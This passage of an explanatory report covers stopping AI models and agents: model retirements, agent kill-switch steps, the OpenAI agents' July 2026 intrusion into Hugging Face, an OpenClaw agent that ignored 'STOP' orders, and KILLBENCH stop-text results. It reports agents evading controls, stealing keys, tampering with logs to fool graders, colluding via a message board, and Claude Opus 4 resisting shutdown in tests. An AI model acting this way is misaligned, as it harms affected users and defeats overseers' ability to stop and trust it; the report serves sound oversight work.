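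Users protested on Reddit and elsewhere. One said they relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, emotional nuance and role-play, and that GPT-5 felt different enough to disrupt their work. By noon in California the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list it as available by default to all paying users on 12 August, five days after GPT-5's launch. VentureBeat reported that Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

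OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly in part because the model had never stopped running. API customers were still using it, so the company only had to make it available again in ChatGPT and find enough computers for the extra traffic. If OpenAI had switched the model off everywhere and given its chips to GPT-5, restoring it would probably have taken longer.

Users' attachment to the model was also a safety problem. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who pointed to OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. That is a reason to replace the model, but losing it overnight could harm people who already relied on it for advice, so for some users an abrupt stop did not lead to a safe state. VentureBeat later reported that a critic named Terre saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence of a fault in the model, because it had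 become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement.

Both arguments support a gradual retirement with help for the people affected, and OpenAI moved roughly in that direction. It made GPT-5 warmer on 15 August and later added more control over ChatGPT's personality. In its announcement of 29 January, OpenAI (2026) explained that users had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It believed that newer models now met those needs. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days after the announcement, although it had promised "plenty of notice".

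By then only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. The true number may have been higher, since Willison had put weekly users at 700 million six months earlier. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Fortune quoted one user who wrote that other models could say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

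When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it gave business and education customers seven more weeks to use the model in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

| Where people used GPT-4o | Scheduled end |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chats in ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| Standard deployments on Azure | 31 March 2026 |
| Custom GPTs of business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
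| Other deployments on Azure | 1 October 2026 |
| Pinned versions in OpenAI's API | 14 January 2027 |

The schedule runs for eleven months. ChatGPT's voice and image features also continued, because they use separate models with a similar base. If someone had discovered a dangerous fault in that base, retiring the text model from ChatGPT would have left the fault in all these other places.

OpenAI has since given some users of ChatGPT more time. In May 2026 it gave 30 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3. In August 2025 it also gave 30 days' notice that it would retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice mode, but kept the feature when users objected. A developer can accept such delays when it is retiring a product to simplify its service, but they would be dangerous if the product were causing harm.

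### Keeping the weights of retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic calls this a small and low-cost step. Keeping models in service is much more expensive, since the cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models offered.

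To restore a model, a developer needs more than the stored weights. The developer also needs available chips, software that can still run the old files, and the prompts and safeguards used with the model. The longer the model has been off, the more likely it is that engineers will need to rebuild some of these. They can do that work after the shutdown, but they can't recreate deleted weights.

According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and, on request, to software developers. Anthropic made this exception to its usual practice because many users and researchers found Opus 3 unusually compelling, and it has not promised to do the same for other models. A model listed as retired may therefore still be running, so anyone checking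 whether a shutdown was complete would have to look beyond the developer's list.

If a model was stopped because it is dangerous, keeping a copy means that someone can steal it or a later management can put it back into service. Deleting every copy would prevent this but would also destroy evidence.

Anthropic also consults models before retiring them. Staff interview the model about its development and use, record its preferences about future models, and keep the transcripts with the weights. The company does not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement, but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users attached to particular models. Anthropic did both, and after interviewing Claude Opus 3, it gave that model a newsletter to publish essays in.

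Anthropic conducts these interviews for two main reasons. It is unsure whether models have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It is also concerned about safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and sometimes behaved harmfully when the scenario left it no other way to object. The company hopes that models will react less badly if it handles retirements in ways they find less troubling.

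In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that Anthropic and other developers still handle retirement badly. Starlight presents evidence that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that newer ones are much less so, and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. A simpler possibility is that Anthropic trained them to regard retirement more calmly, which the company says is part of its approach. Asking the models can't settle which explanation is right, because training also affects their answers.

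A model's attitude toward being stopped has little effect on whether the stop works if the model only answers requests, because the routing layer can refuse requests without the model's cooperation. The attitude matters more if the model can act through tools before the stop takes effect. An emergency would leave no time to interview the model first, but a developer that had kept the weights could run the model privately and interview it later.

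### From planned retirements to emergencies

Anthropic has retired twenty model versions since November 2024, all on a schedule. A developer sets a 60-day notice period based on how long it is willing to wait for customers to switch models. The engineering work at the end may take only minutes.

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 is closer to an emergency because users had no warning. It shows that a developer can quickly move a very large number of people to another model. But OpenAI chose the date and had spent months preparing GPT-5. In an emergency, the faulty model might be the newest and busiest one, and the developer would have to move its traffic to an older model running on far fewer computers.

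People also reacted differently to OpenAI's two reversals because the one in April 2025 removed an update that was a few days old and restored the model they knew, while the one in August took that model away. This matters in an emergency because a developer can expect much more resistance when it removes a familiar model, and businesses that have built the model into their work may add to it. If the developer gives in, as OpenAI did within a day, the model goes back into use. OpenAI might have held firm if it had removed GPT-4o because of an urgent danger, but we can't tell from this episode.

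Planned retirements are least useful as a guide to what happens when a model has to stop and nothing can safely replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic recommend a replacement for each model they retire, and advise customers to test it and switch before the deadline. But a fault in a shared base model or training method could also affect the replacement and earlier versions. Rolling back would then not remove the fault, and the developer would have to refuse all requests. Customers could keep working only if they had arranged a fallback from another developer, or one that didn't use AI.

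## Stopping agents and the tasks they have started

When a developer withdraws a chatbot's model, the service stops once the last answers finish. An agent acts through other software, so the tasks it has started can continue after it is stopped. By the time someone tries to stop it, it may have started programs, sent instructions to other companies' servers, handed work to sub-agents and scheduled overnight jobs.

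### Why refusing further model output is not enough

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and at ten in the morning an accountant notices payments for forged invoices. The model's developer blocks the company's account, so the harness gets an error the next time it calls the model. The payments continue because an hour earlier the agent wrote a script that works through a list of 400 invoices without calling the model. The bank is holding another batch of payments for release at noon. A scheduled job will start a new session at midnight, and if the developer has restored the account by then, the agent will resume paying forged invoices.

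The harness may also switch to another model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents and found nine that let users choose between models from different developers. If a company has set up automatic switching in case of outages, one developer's refusal only moves the work to another developer's model.

### The order of a clean stop

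The company in this example has seven things to do, roughly in the order below.

| Step | What it stops | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Block new tasks | New work from users, emails or other software | The task already under way |
| Pause the harness | The agent's next action | Scripts and sub-agents that run as separate programs |
| End sub-agents | Work the agent has delegated | Access rights that another program can still use |
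| Revoke credentials | Further use of the bank, email and other accounts | Instructions those services have already accepted |
| Cancel queued and scheduled jobs | The noon payments and the midnight session | Connections that are already open |
| Close connections | Sessions that outlast the password or key that opened them | Changes the agent has already made |
| Inspect and repair | Lasting effects of false records, stray accounts and leftover programs | Anything still running, which can undo the repairs |

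Blocking new tasks means switching off whatever starts the agent, which often isn't a person. Staufer and colleagues found six agents that can start work without human involvement when an email arrives or a database changes. If the company leaves such a trigger on, each forged invoice that arrives by email will create more work while staff are trying to clear the backlog.

Staff should pause the harness rather than kill it, because its memory may hold the only list of the sub-agents it started and the jobs it scheduled. They should also pause it before revoking its credentials, because an active agent that finds a credential revoked may look for another way to get access. In a technical report on an incident in July 2026, OpenAI found that some of its models had increasingly learned during training to probe their surroundings, particularly when the tools or internet access they expected were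 missing. But if money is leaving the account every few seconds, the company should revoke the bank credential immediately and accept the risk.

Revoking a credential affects every program that uses it, including programs nobody remembers, but it can be slow. Some services check only a credential's signature and expiry date, so they may accept a revoked one until it expires. In the July incident, agents obtained access tokens valid for a year. Agents also stole a signing key, the secret that a service uses to issue credentials. Days later, agents running a different model found leftover key material and used it to create a new administrator credential. Once a signing key has leaked, the operator has to replace it, because anyone who has it can issue credentials faster than staff can revoke them.

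Scheduled jobs are easy to forget because nothing is running when staff look. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) describes two mechanisms for recurring work, "heartbeat" and "cron", in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw also keeps files that may survive from one session to the next. If someone ends only the current session, the agent could be working again the next morning.

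For the final inspection, staff should compare the agent's own log with records the agent could not write to, such as the bank's statement. OpenAI found that models in the July incident had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to fool the software grading them. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately used.

The agent must not be able to change the software that contains the controls for all seven steps, or the access rights those controls depend on. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, and an agent can also disable a control by accident. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) explains that OpenClaw typically runs with all the rights of the person who installed it and can reach its own source code. In theory, a malicious instruction hidden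 in a file or web page could lead OpenClaw to switch off its own security features, and a stop button in the same code would be just as vulnerable. An owner can fix this after installation by running the agent under a restricted account and keeping the stop control on another machine.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents that ran in separate virtual computers and used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had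 to stop these agents, and for a while neither knew the other was dealing with the same ones.

OpenAI had an early chance to stop the agents on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were leaving each other messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal software service, OpenAI took that service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July with the same models and the same kind of task. The agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC.

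Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. These ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The earliest actions were preparations on other companies' systems, and OpenAI dates the break-in at Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July. Hugging Face ended the intrusion by fixing the flaws, removing the agents' footholds, rebuilding the affected machines, and replacing credentials. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible.

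Hugging Face didn't need to know whose agents they were, because it controlled the machines and accounts they were using. But it could stop them only on its own systems. The agents carried on inside OpenAI's network, where another alert went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. It also began revoking credentials that day, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which led OpenAI to realise that its own agents were probably the intruders.

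| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and decision not to stop, 27 June | First action Hugging Face recovered, 9 July | 12 days |
| First recovered action, 9 July | Last recovered action, 13 July | 4 days 11 hours 46 minutes |
| Last recovered action, 13 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 5 days 21 hours 49 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
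| Hugging Face's public disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents, 20 July | 4 days |
| Alert and decision not to stop, 27 June | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July | 22 days |

A faster switch would have made little difference to the 22 days, because staff decided to let the run continue after the monitoring tool detected something in June. An internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not understand what the messages meant. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. A stop on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI could have restarted the test a few days later, as it did in July.

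During the five and a half hours on 19 July, agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, which put the software that had raised the alarm at risk. One agent created an administrator account at 16:48. Staff deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. Early on 20 July, they also shut down six groups of programs that the models had started, disabled 311 folders that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts.

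OpenAI was in an unusually good position to stop these agents because it owned the models, ran the harness, and had no customers who would lose a service. Even so, staff did not report until 23 July that every job using this family of research models had shut down, and on 29 July they found one more version running. A company whose agents run on several other firms' servers would probably take longer to find them all.

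Hugging Face also had a lot to inspect, and used AI agents to read more than 17,000 recorded events. It estimates that they did in hours what usually takes days. It first tried models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need one.

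### The stops OpenAI added afterwards

OpenAI's response to the incident included isolating its research systems more strictly and changing how it trains its models. The most important changes for stopping agents affect how it detects concerning activity and decides what to do about it. OpenAI has expanded its use of AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions. They now cover all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

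OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds a rule that OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of a severe page that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, whereas in June they let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

People still have to carry out that pause. In August OpenAI was building software to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page, and tools to halt every test of a given type across the company. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

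If staff meet both 30-minute targets, detection and decision together take up to an hour. The actions that Hugging Face recovered average about 2.7 a minute, so a group of agents working at that rate could complete roughly 160 more before the order to pause. An hour is much shorter than 22 days, but an agent could still delete a database in that time.

OpenAI can pause on weak evidence because a false alarm only delays an experiment. A bank or hospital that adopted the same rule would need a fallback for each pause. OpenAI's new monitoring controls also add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

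OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had used what it learned from the incident to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The monitors won't have that advantage if the next incident looks different.

### The OpenClaw user who ran to her computer

A person running one agent at home has no on-call staff. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta AI, described trying to stop OpenClaw from deleting her email. She had told it to suggest messages to delete or archive and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the earlier conversation to make room. Her instruction was lost in this process, which is called compaction.

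Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post with a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept issuing commands to delete old messages. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it. She later wrote to the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

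The evidence is Yue's own account and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the case as something she reported. The screenshots don't show why her messages didn't stop the agent. The harness may have held them until the current run finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. One of the agent's commands also included the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that command started a loop on the computer, the loop could have continued even after the model agreed to stop.

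Both of Yue's safeguards, the instruction to wait and the order to stop, were text for the model to read. Ending the processes worked because the operating system did it without the model's involvement. She might have been able to do something similar from her phone by revoking the agent's access in her email account's security settings. Afterwards the agent apologised and promised not to do it again, but the promise was also only text, which another compaction could remove.

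### Authenticated stop commands

An agent can also be too willing to stop. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes an agent that obeyed a shutdown request from a stranger with no authority over it, whereas Yue's agent carried on when its owner told it to stop. A model that receives orders as ordinary text has to infer who sent them and how much they matter.

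In the July incident, agents at OpenAI had the same trouble with messages from one another. One agent paused because it doubted that it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. In a different message, an agent complained that some agents had "ignored our pause requests".

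The remedy is to have conventional software check the order before anything acts on it. The check could work like this:

1. The owner's phone or control panel writes a short command containing the agent's name, the action, the time, and a number that it will never use again.
2. It signs the command with a private key, a secret stored on that device.
3. A program outside the agent's control checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks that this person may stop this agent. It rejects commands that are old or that repeat a number, so nobody can record a genuine order and send it again.
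4. The program carries out the stop without asking the model, and reports which parts have stopped.

Whoever runs the harness can add this after release. Websites can already use similar technology to identify some visitors. Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests so that a site can confirm where they came from.

It is harder to decide who should be able to stop an agent. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, so, as Perez points out, someone can press it without cause and injure the riders. But if too few people can stop an agent, Yue's problem could recur, because the only person able to stop it might be asleep. Many companies could sensibly compromise by letting any employee pause an agent, but letting only a few people shut it down completely or restart it. Pausing an agent too readily usually does less harm than pausing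 it too reluctantly. This is less true when the agent runs something people depend on, because someone could pause it as an attack.

### Stopping an agent through what it reads

The operator of a website that someone else's agent is attacking can't shut the agent down directly, but does control the pages it reads. Lee, Kim and Park built a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to test whether text on a page could make a malicious agent stop, and reported the results in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2026).

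The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, covering eight kinds of misuse such as harassment, collecting personal data and looking for security holes. They disguised the requests with ten known techniques for getting past a model's refusals. They put a stopping text on the second page each agent visited, and counted a run as a success if the agent halted as soon as it encountered the text, before doing anything harmful. The main score leaves out runs in which the model refused before reaching the text.

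The study tested four kinds of text: a handwritten command, a notice citing computer-crime laws, a string of characters optimised against a small model, and AutoGuard, a hidden passage selected by an automated search. To see how the texts affected legitimate users, the study also ran 250 harmless tasks on one model, GPT-5.2.

| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted, on average | Harmless tasks completed |
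|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The averages combine very different results from different models. AutoGuard stopped 98% of the eligible runs by a version of Grok-4.3 that could also process images. Across all four texts, the average stop rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and only 8.9% for Gemma4. The legal notice stopped 73% of eligible runs by the standard GPT-5.2 agent, but almost none by a model altered to remove its refusals.

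An attacker can also tell the agent in advance to ignore such texts. In tests where the agent had standing instructions to ignore any stop signal on a page, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4% and the handwritten command's to 7.7%. The people a website most needs to stop can write such instructions in a minute, so the method is least reliable against them.

Interrupting harmless tasks is an equally serious problem. A shop that put the handwritten command on its pages would turn away nearly every customer who used an agent like the one in the test. As with the stranger's shutdown request, the agent cannot verify that whoever wrote the text has the authority to stop it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of their texts reliably separates malicious agents from legitimate ones. They suggest placing such text only on sensitive pages, like those for payments or bulk downloads, and regard it as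 a stopgap until sites and agents have an authenticated channel.

Results in real use would probably be worse, because every agent that reached the second page in these tests received the text, while other agents might skip the page or cut the text out. The researchers ran each combination only once, and measured whether the agent halted, not whether harm occurred.

A website operator can usually do better by refusing the agent's requests or blocking its account. This works whether or not the model cooperates, as it did at Hugging Face, but the operator first has to recognise the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifying details, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

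### Stop features that companies sell

Customers choosing an agent mostly have to rely on what the seller publishes about how to stop it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that can run on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The other six fall into neither group. Some business platforms only let customers stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, which makes staff more reluctant to act when a single agent misbehaves.

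Users also need to be able to notice a problem and interrupt the agent. Five of the agents did not let users easily intervene once a task had begun. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only notified customers when they reached a usage limit.

The Index describes products as of the end of 2025, and some sellers may have added controls since then. Its researchers read documentation and sometimes tried demonstrations but did not test how the agents behaved, so the evidence for the 20 documented stops is mostly sellers' claims. Some agents may also have undocumented stops, but these are of little use to a customer who can't find the instructions in an emergency.

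OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature called "auto-review", in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they happen, and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on records from the July incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. In a separate test, it found that agents attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often when they used Codex's normal harness and instructions. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, using an incident it had already studied. Auto-review also checks one action at a time, and doesn't cancel jobs the agent has already scheduled or remove accounts it has already created.

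Any product sold as a kill switch for agents can act only on the part of the system it controls. A gateway between the agent and its tools can block the calls that pass through it, but not those from a script that connects to the bank directly. A service that manages credentials can revoke the ones it issued, but not a password that an employee pasted into the agent's instructions. A button in the seller's control panel may only pause the harness.

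Before relying on such a product, a customer can test it with a harmless agent that starts a sub-agent, a long-running script and a job due in ten minutes. The tester then presses stop and checks what is still running after fifteen minutes. The test is worth repeating with the seller's control panel unavailable, since an outage could coincide with an emergency.

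## Stopping AI built into other companies' products

Most people who use an AI model never deal with the company that made it. They use a claims system, a coding tool or a customer-service chatbot whose seller gets the model from another company. Several companies may stand between the user and the model. Each can shut down the part it controls, but often none of them knows everything that depends on that part.

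### One request through the supply chain

In a hypothetical example, a clerk at an insurance company opens a claim for storm damage and clicks a button to summarise it. The insurer rents the claims software from a software company. The software sends the text to a *gateway*, a service that chooses one of several models for each request according to price, speed and availability. The gateway forwards the request to the cloud host that runs the chosen model, which the host licenses from the developer that trained it. The summary returns by the same route.

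| Company | What it can stop | What it probably doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Its own staff's use of the software | Which model answers |
| Software company | The summary button, for all its customers | What each customer uses the summaries for |
| Gateway | Any model, for every product that goes through the gateway | Who the end users are |
| Cloud host | The model, for all the host's customers | Which products contain it |
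| Developer | The model on its own servers, and elsewhere with the hosts' help | Almost everything about the insurer |

The developer of an AI model can cut off thousands of products at once, but it can't see that an insurer is using one of them to decide which families need emergency housing tonight. A claims manager at the insurer knows this, but can stop only the insurer's own use. If the developer announces that it is withdrawing a model, the manager may not realise that this affects the claims software.

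### Errors, substitutes and halted work

When the developer withdraws the model, the clerk may just see an error, as GitLab's users did when Fable 5 disappeared in June. An error is inconvenient, but at least the clerk knows that something has changed and can read the claim instead.

If the gateway has a fallback rule, it sends the request to another model, and the clerk may not notice. The second model may summarise claims less accurately, or refuse requests that the old one accepted. After the Fable withdrawal, the research firm Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to its other models. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* recommends choosing a substitute for each task based on the task's risk, and pausing any task that can't tolerate lower quality, different safety behaviour or different tool use.

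When software runs unattended, work can halt without anyone noticing. Suppose the insurer's software also sorts new claims overnight. If the sorting program stops at the first error, in the morning staff will find the whole night's claims unsorted.

Automatic fallback is good for the insurer's business, but it can defeat the purpose of a stop. Suppose the insurer's software pays small claims automatically, and a fraud ring submits claims containing hidden instructions to rate them as genuine. The developer discovers that its model is following these instructions and withdraws the model. The gateway switches to a rival's model within seconds. If that model also follows the instructions, the payments continue, and the insurer's control panel shows the service working normally.

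Switching models would have been the right response if the fault had been in the first model's weights, for instance after a bad update. It does little good when the cause is a malicious document, a criminal customer or a badly configured harness, because these remain after the switch. The gateway needs to receive the reason a model is unavailable, because an error code such as 404 is the same whether the developer retired the model on schedule or withdrew it in an emergency.

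Developers and gateway companies could fix this after release, since a gateway is conventional software. A developer could attach a reason to each refusal, and the gateway could then switch models after an outage but, after a safety stop, hold the work for a person to check. The companies would first have to agree on a common set of reasons. They would also have to decide whether a developer may warn others about a customer it has blocked, since otherwise the gateway may switch that customer to a competitor's model.

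Cloud systems can similarly undo a stop without changing the model. *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an A-Team Insight article for financial technology firms, explains that these firms' applications use backup regions and automatic restarts to stay available. If someone shuts down one location, traffic may move to another, copies of the software may restart there, and queued tasks may continue.

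### GitHub Copilot's removal of Fable 5

GitHub's Copilot shows how a downstream company can handle a withdrawal well. Anthropic announced on the evening of 12 June that it was suspending Fable 5, and GitHub suspended the model across every version of Copilot within hours. Three days earlier, GitHub had listed ten places where customers could choose Fable, including its website, its mobile app and several code editors made by other companies.

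GitHub probably didn't stop much activity by doing this, since requests for Fable would have failed anyway once Anthropic refused them. It mainly spared its customers the confusion of choosing a model that no longer worked. Customers could still choose Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, because Copilot already let them pick from a menu.

The timing also helped, because few companies can have depended on Fable yet. It was new and still being rolled out gradually to Copilot's customers, and business customers could use it only if an administrator had switched it on.

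A substitute model can also come with different terms. In Copilot, Anthropic could keep customers' requests and answers from Fable, but the other Claude models were covered by an agreement not to retain data. A company that moved from Fable to Opus therefore got stricter privacy. A gateway that moved requests from Opus to Fable could break a customer's privacy rules without anyone having decided to switch.

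Copilot lost Fable again for a few hours in July, this time partially and by accident. According to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026), a fault at the company supplying the model caused errors from 17:33 to 22:04 UTC on 16 July. An average of 1.4% of requests failed, with a peak of 30.85%. GitHub told users to pick another model or choose "Auto", which selects one for them. It posted its first notice at 21:05, more than three and a half hours after the errors began. A downstream company may be slow to notice a partial failure, and it can't repair a model that someone else runs.

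It is unclear how many companies could switch models as easily as Copilot's users can. A company might pay for several models but have tested only one on a particular task. Counting the companies that subscribe to several models would therefore overstate how many could switch easily. A better measure would be how many have moved a real task to a second model and checked the results.

### Finding out where a model is used

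A company has to know which of its systems use a model before it can stop that model or prepare a substitute. A-Team Insight recommends that firms keep inventories of their AI systems and maps of what depends on them. Each entry should list where the system runs, the data and tools it can reach, the identities it uses and the business processes it can affect. It should also list who can stop the system and what takes over when they do.

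Without such a record, people trying to stop a dangerous system may have to choose between leaving it running and shutting down infrastructure it shares with other services. A-Team Insight warns that in finance, this infrastructure may include trading, settlement and risk systems unrelated to the incident.

A company can compile an inventory after it has started using AI, but it needs its suppliers' help. The insurer could search its network records for connections to the developer, or block those connections and see what stops working. Either method would find software on the insurer's own computers that calls the model directly, but would miss the claims software, whose requests leave from the software company's servers. The insurer has to ask the software company about those requests, and the software company may have to ask its gateway provider. The answer can change whenever the gateway's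 rules change.

The best time for a customer to demand this information is when it signs the contract. It can require suppliers to name the models in their products, give notice before changing those models, and say what the product does if a model becomes unavailable. A customer that first asks during an emergency has to wait for replies from suppliers busy with the same emergency.

### Functions that cannot simply stop

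If the insurer's summaries stop, staff can read the claims themselves, though more slowly. Other functions need continuous control, so a fallback has to take over before the interruption causes harm. For a car on a motorway, that means within seconds. An electricity grid allows little longer, because its operators have to keep supply and demand matched at every moment. A hospital patient receiving a powerful drug through a pump may have minutes, while a scan awaiting a routine reading can often wait a day. A team of experts who can arrive in an hour would therefore be adequate for the scan but too late for the car.

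An operator can refuse new trips remotely, but a self-driving car already carrying passengers needs enough working software on board to reach a safe place. Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan did not reach one when they froze in traffic. An operator could add that software in an update if the car has suitable sensors and computers. A car that depends on a distant server to steer may need new hardware.

Medical equipment can often fall back on a simpler mode. Some automated insulin pumps return to a preset rate when they lose their sensor readings, which is worse than continuous adjustment but much better than no insulin. A grid operator could hand control from an AI system to conventional software with wider safety margins, and accept higher costs until the AI returns. Both fallbacks work only if someone has kept the simpler controller installed and its settings suited to present conditions.

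### The proposal for safe fallback

Advocates of a rule called *safe fallback* want regulators to require such preparations. Each important use of AI would need a plan for taking the system offline quickly without seriously damaging the work it does. The milder version lets a weaker but more trusted AI model take over. The stricter version requires the user to be able to operate without AI, using conventional software or people. The rule is usually compared to the requirement that hospitals keep backup power even though the mains rarely fail.

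A company that uses AI to watch for cyberattacks might have a safe fallback that works as follows. When the developer learns that the model may be helping attackers, it sends the company a fallback notice and routes the company's requests to an older model, using instructions that both companies have already tested with that model. Human security experts help monitor for attacks, because the older model will miss more of them. Once the developer has found and fixed the problem, the company returns to the original model in stages. Staff have rehearsed these steps, so nobody has to design the procedure during the emergency.

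The case for making a fallback compulsory is that it also benefits people who don't pay for it. A power company saves money by getting rid of its old controller, but the public bears much of the damage if officials cannot stop a dangerous model because the grid depends on it. A fallback also lets officials decide sooner, because they will wait for stronger evidence if they expect a stop to kill patients than if they expect it to delay appointments.

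Opponents can fairly object to the cost, since a hospital would have to maintain two systems and keep enough trained staff to do work that the AI normally does. People who rarely do a task get worse at it, so a written plan to return to manual work may fail after a few years unless staff practise. Switching off a working medical system for a drill could hurt someone, but hospitals could reduce that risk by drilling one ward at a time, with the AI ready to resume.

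A fallback can also fail together with the system it replaces, because the two models may share a fault, as can happen with a rollback, or run on the same cloud host. If a whole industry falls back to one older model at once, there may not be enough computers to run it. The stricter version of the rule avoids these problems, but it may be impossible to follow where AI handles more work than people ever did. In that case, the plan has to list which work will stop. For example, a clinic might continue with urgent scans only.

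The rule therefore makes most sense where stopping the AI would threaten lives or essential supplies. Applying it to every company with a chatbot would be expensive and add very little protection. Hospitals and power companies should have to pass a test rather than produce a document, because the Pentagon's experience in 2026 shows how long it takes to replace a model when no substitute is ready.

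### How long the Pentagon took to remove Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, partly through products made by contractors. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. This account comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over what followed.

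On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months.

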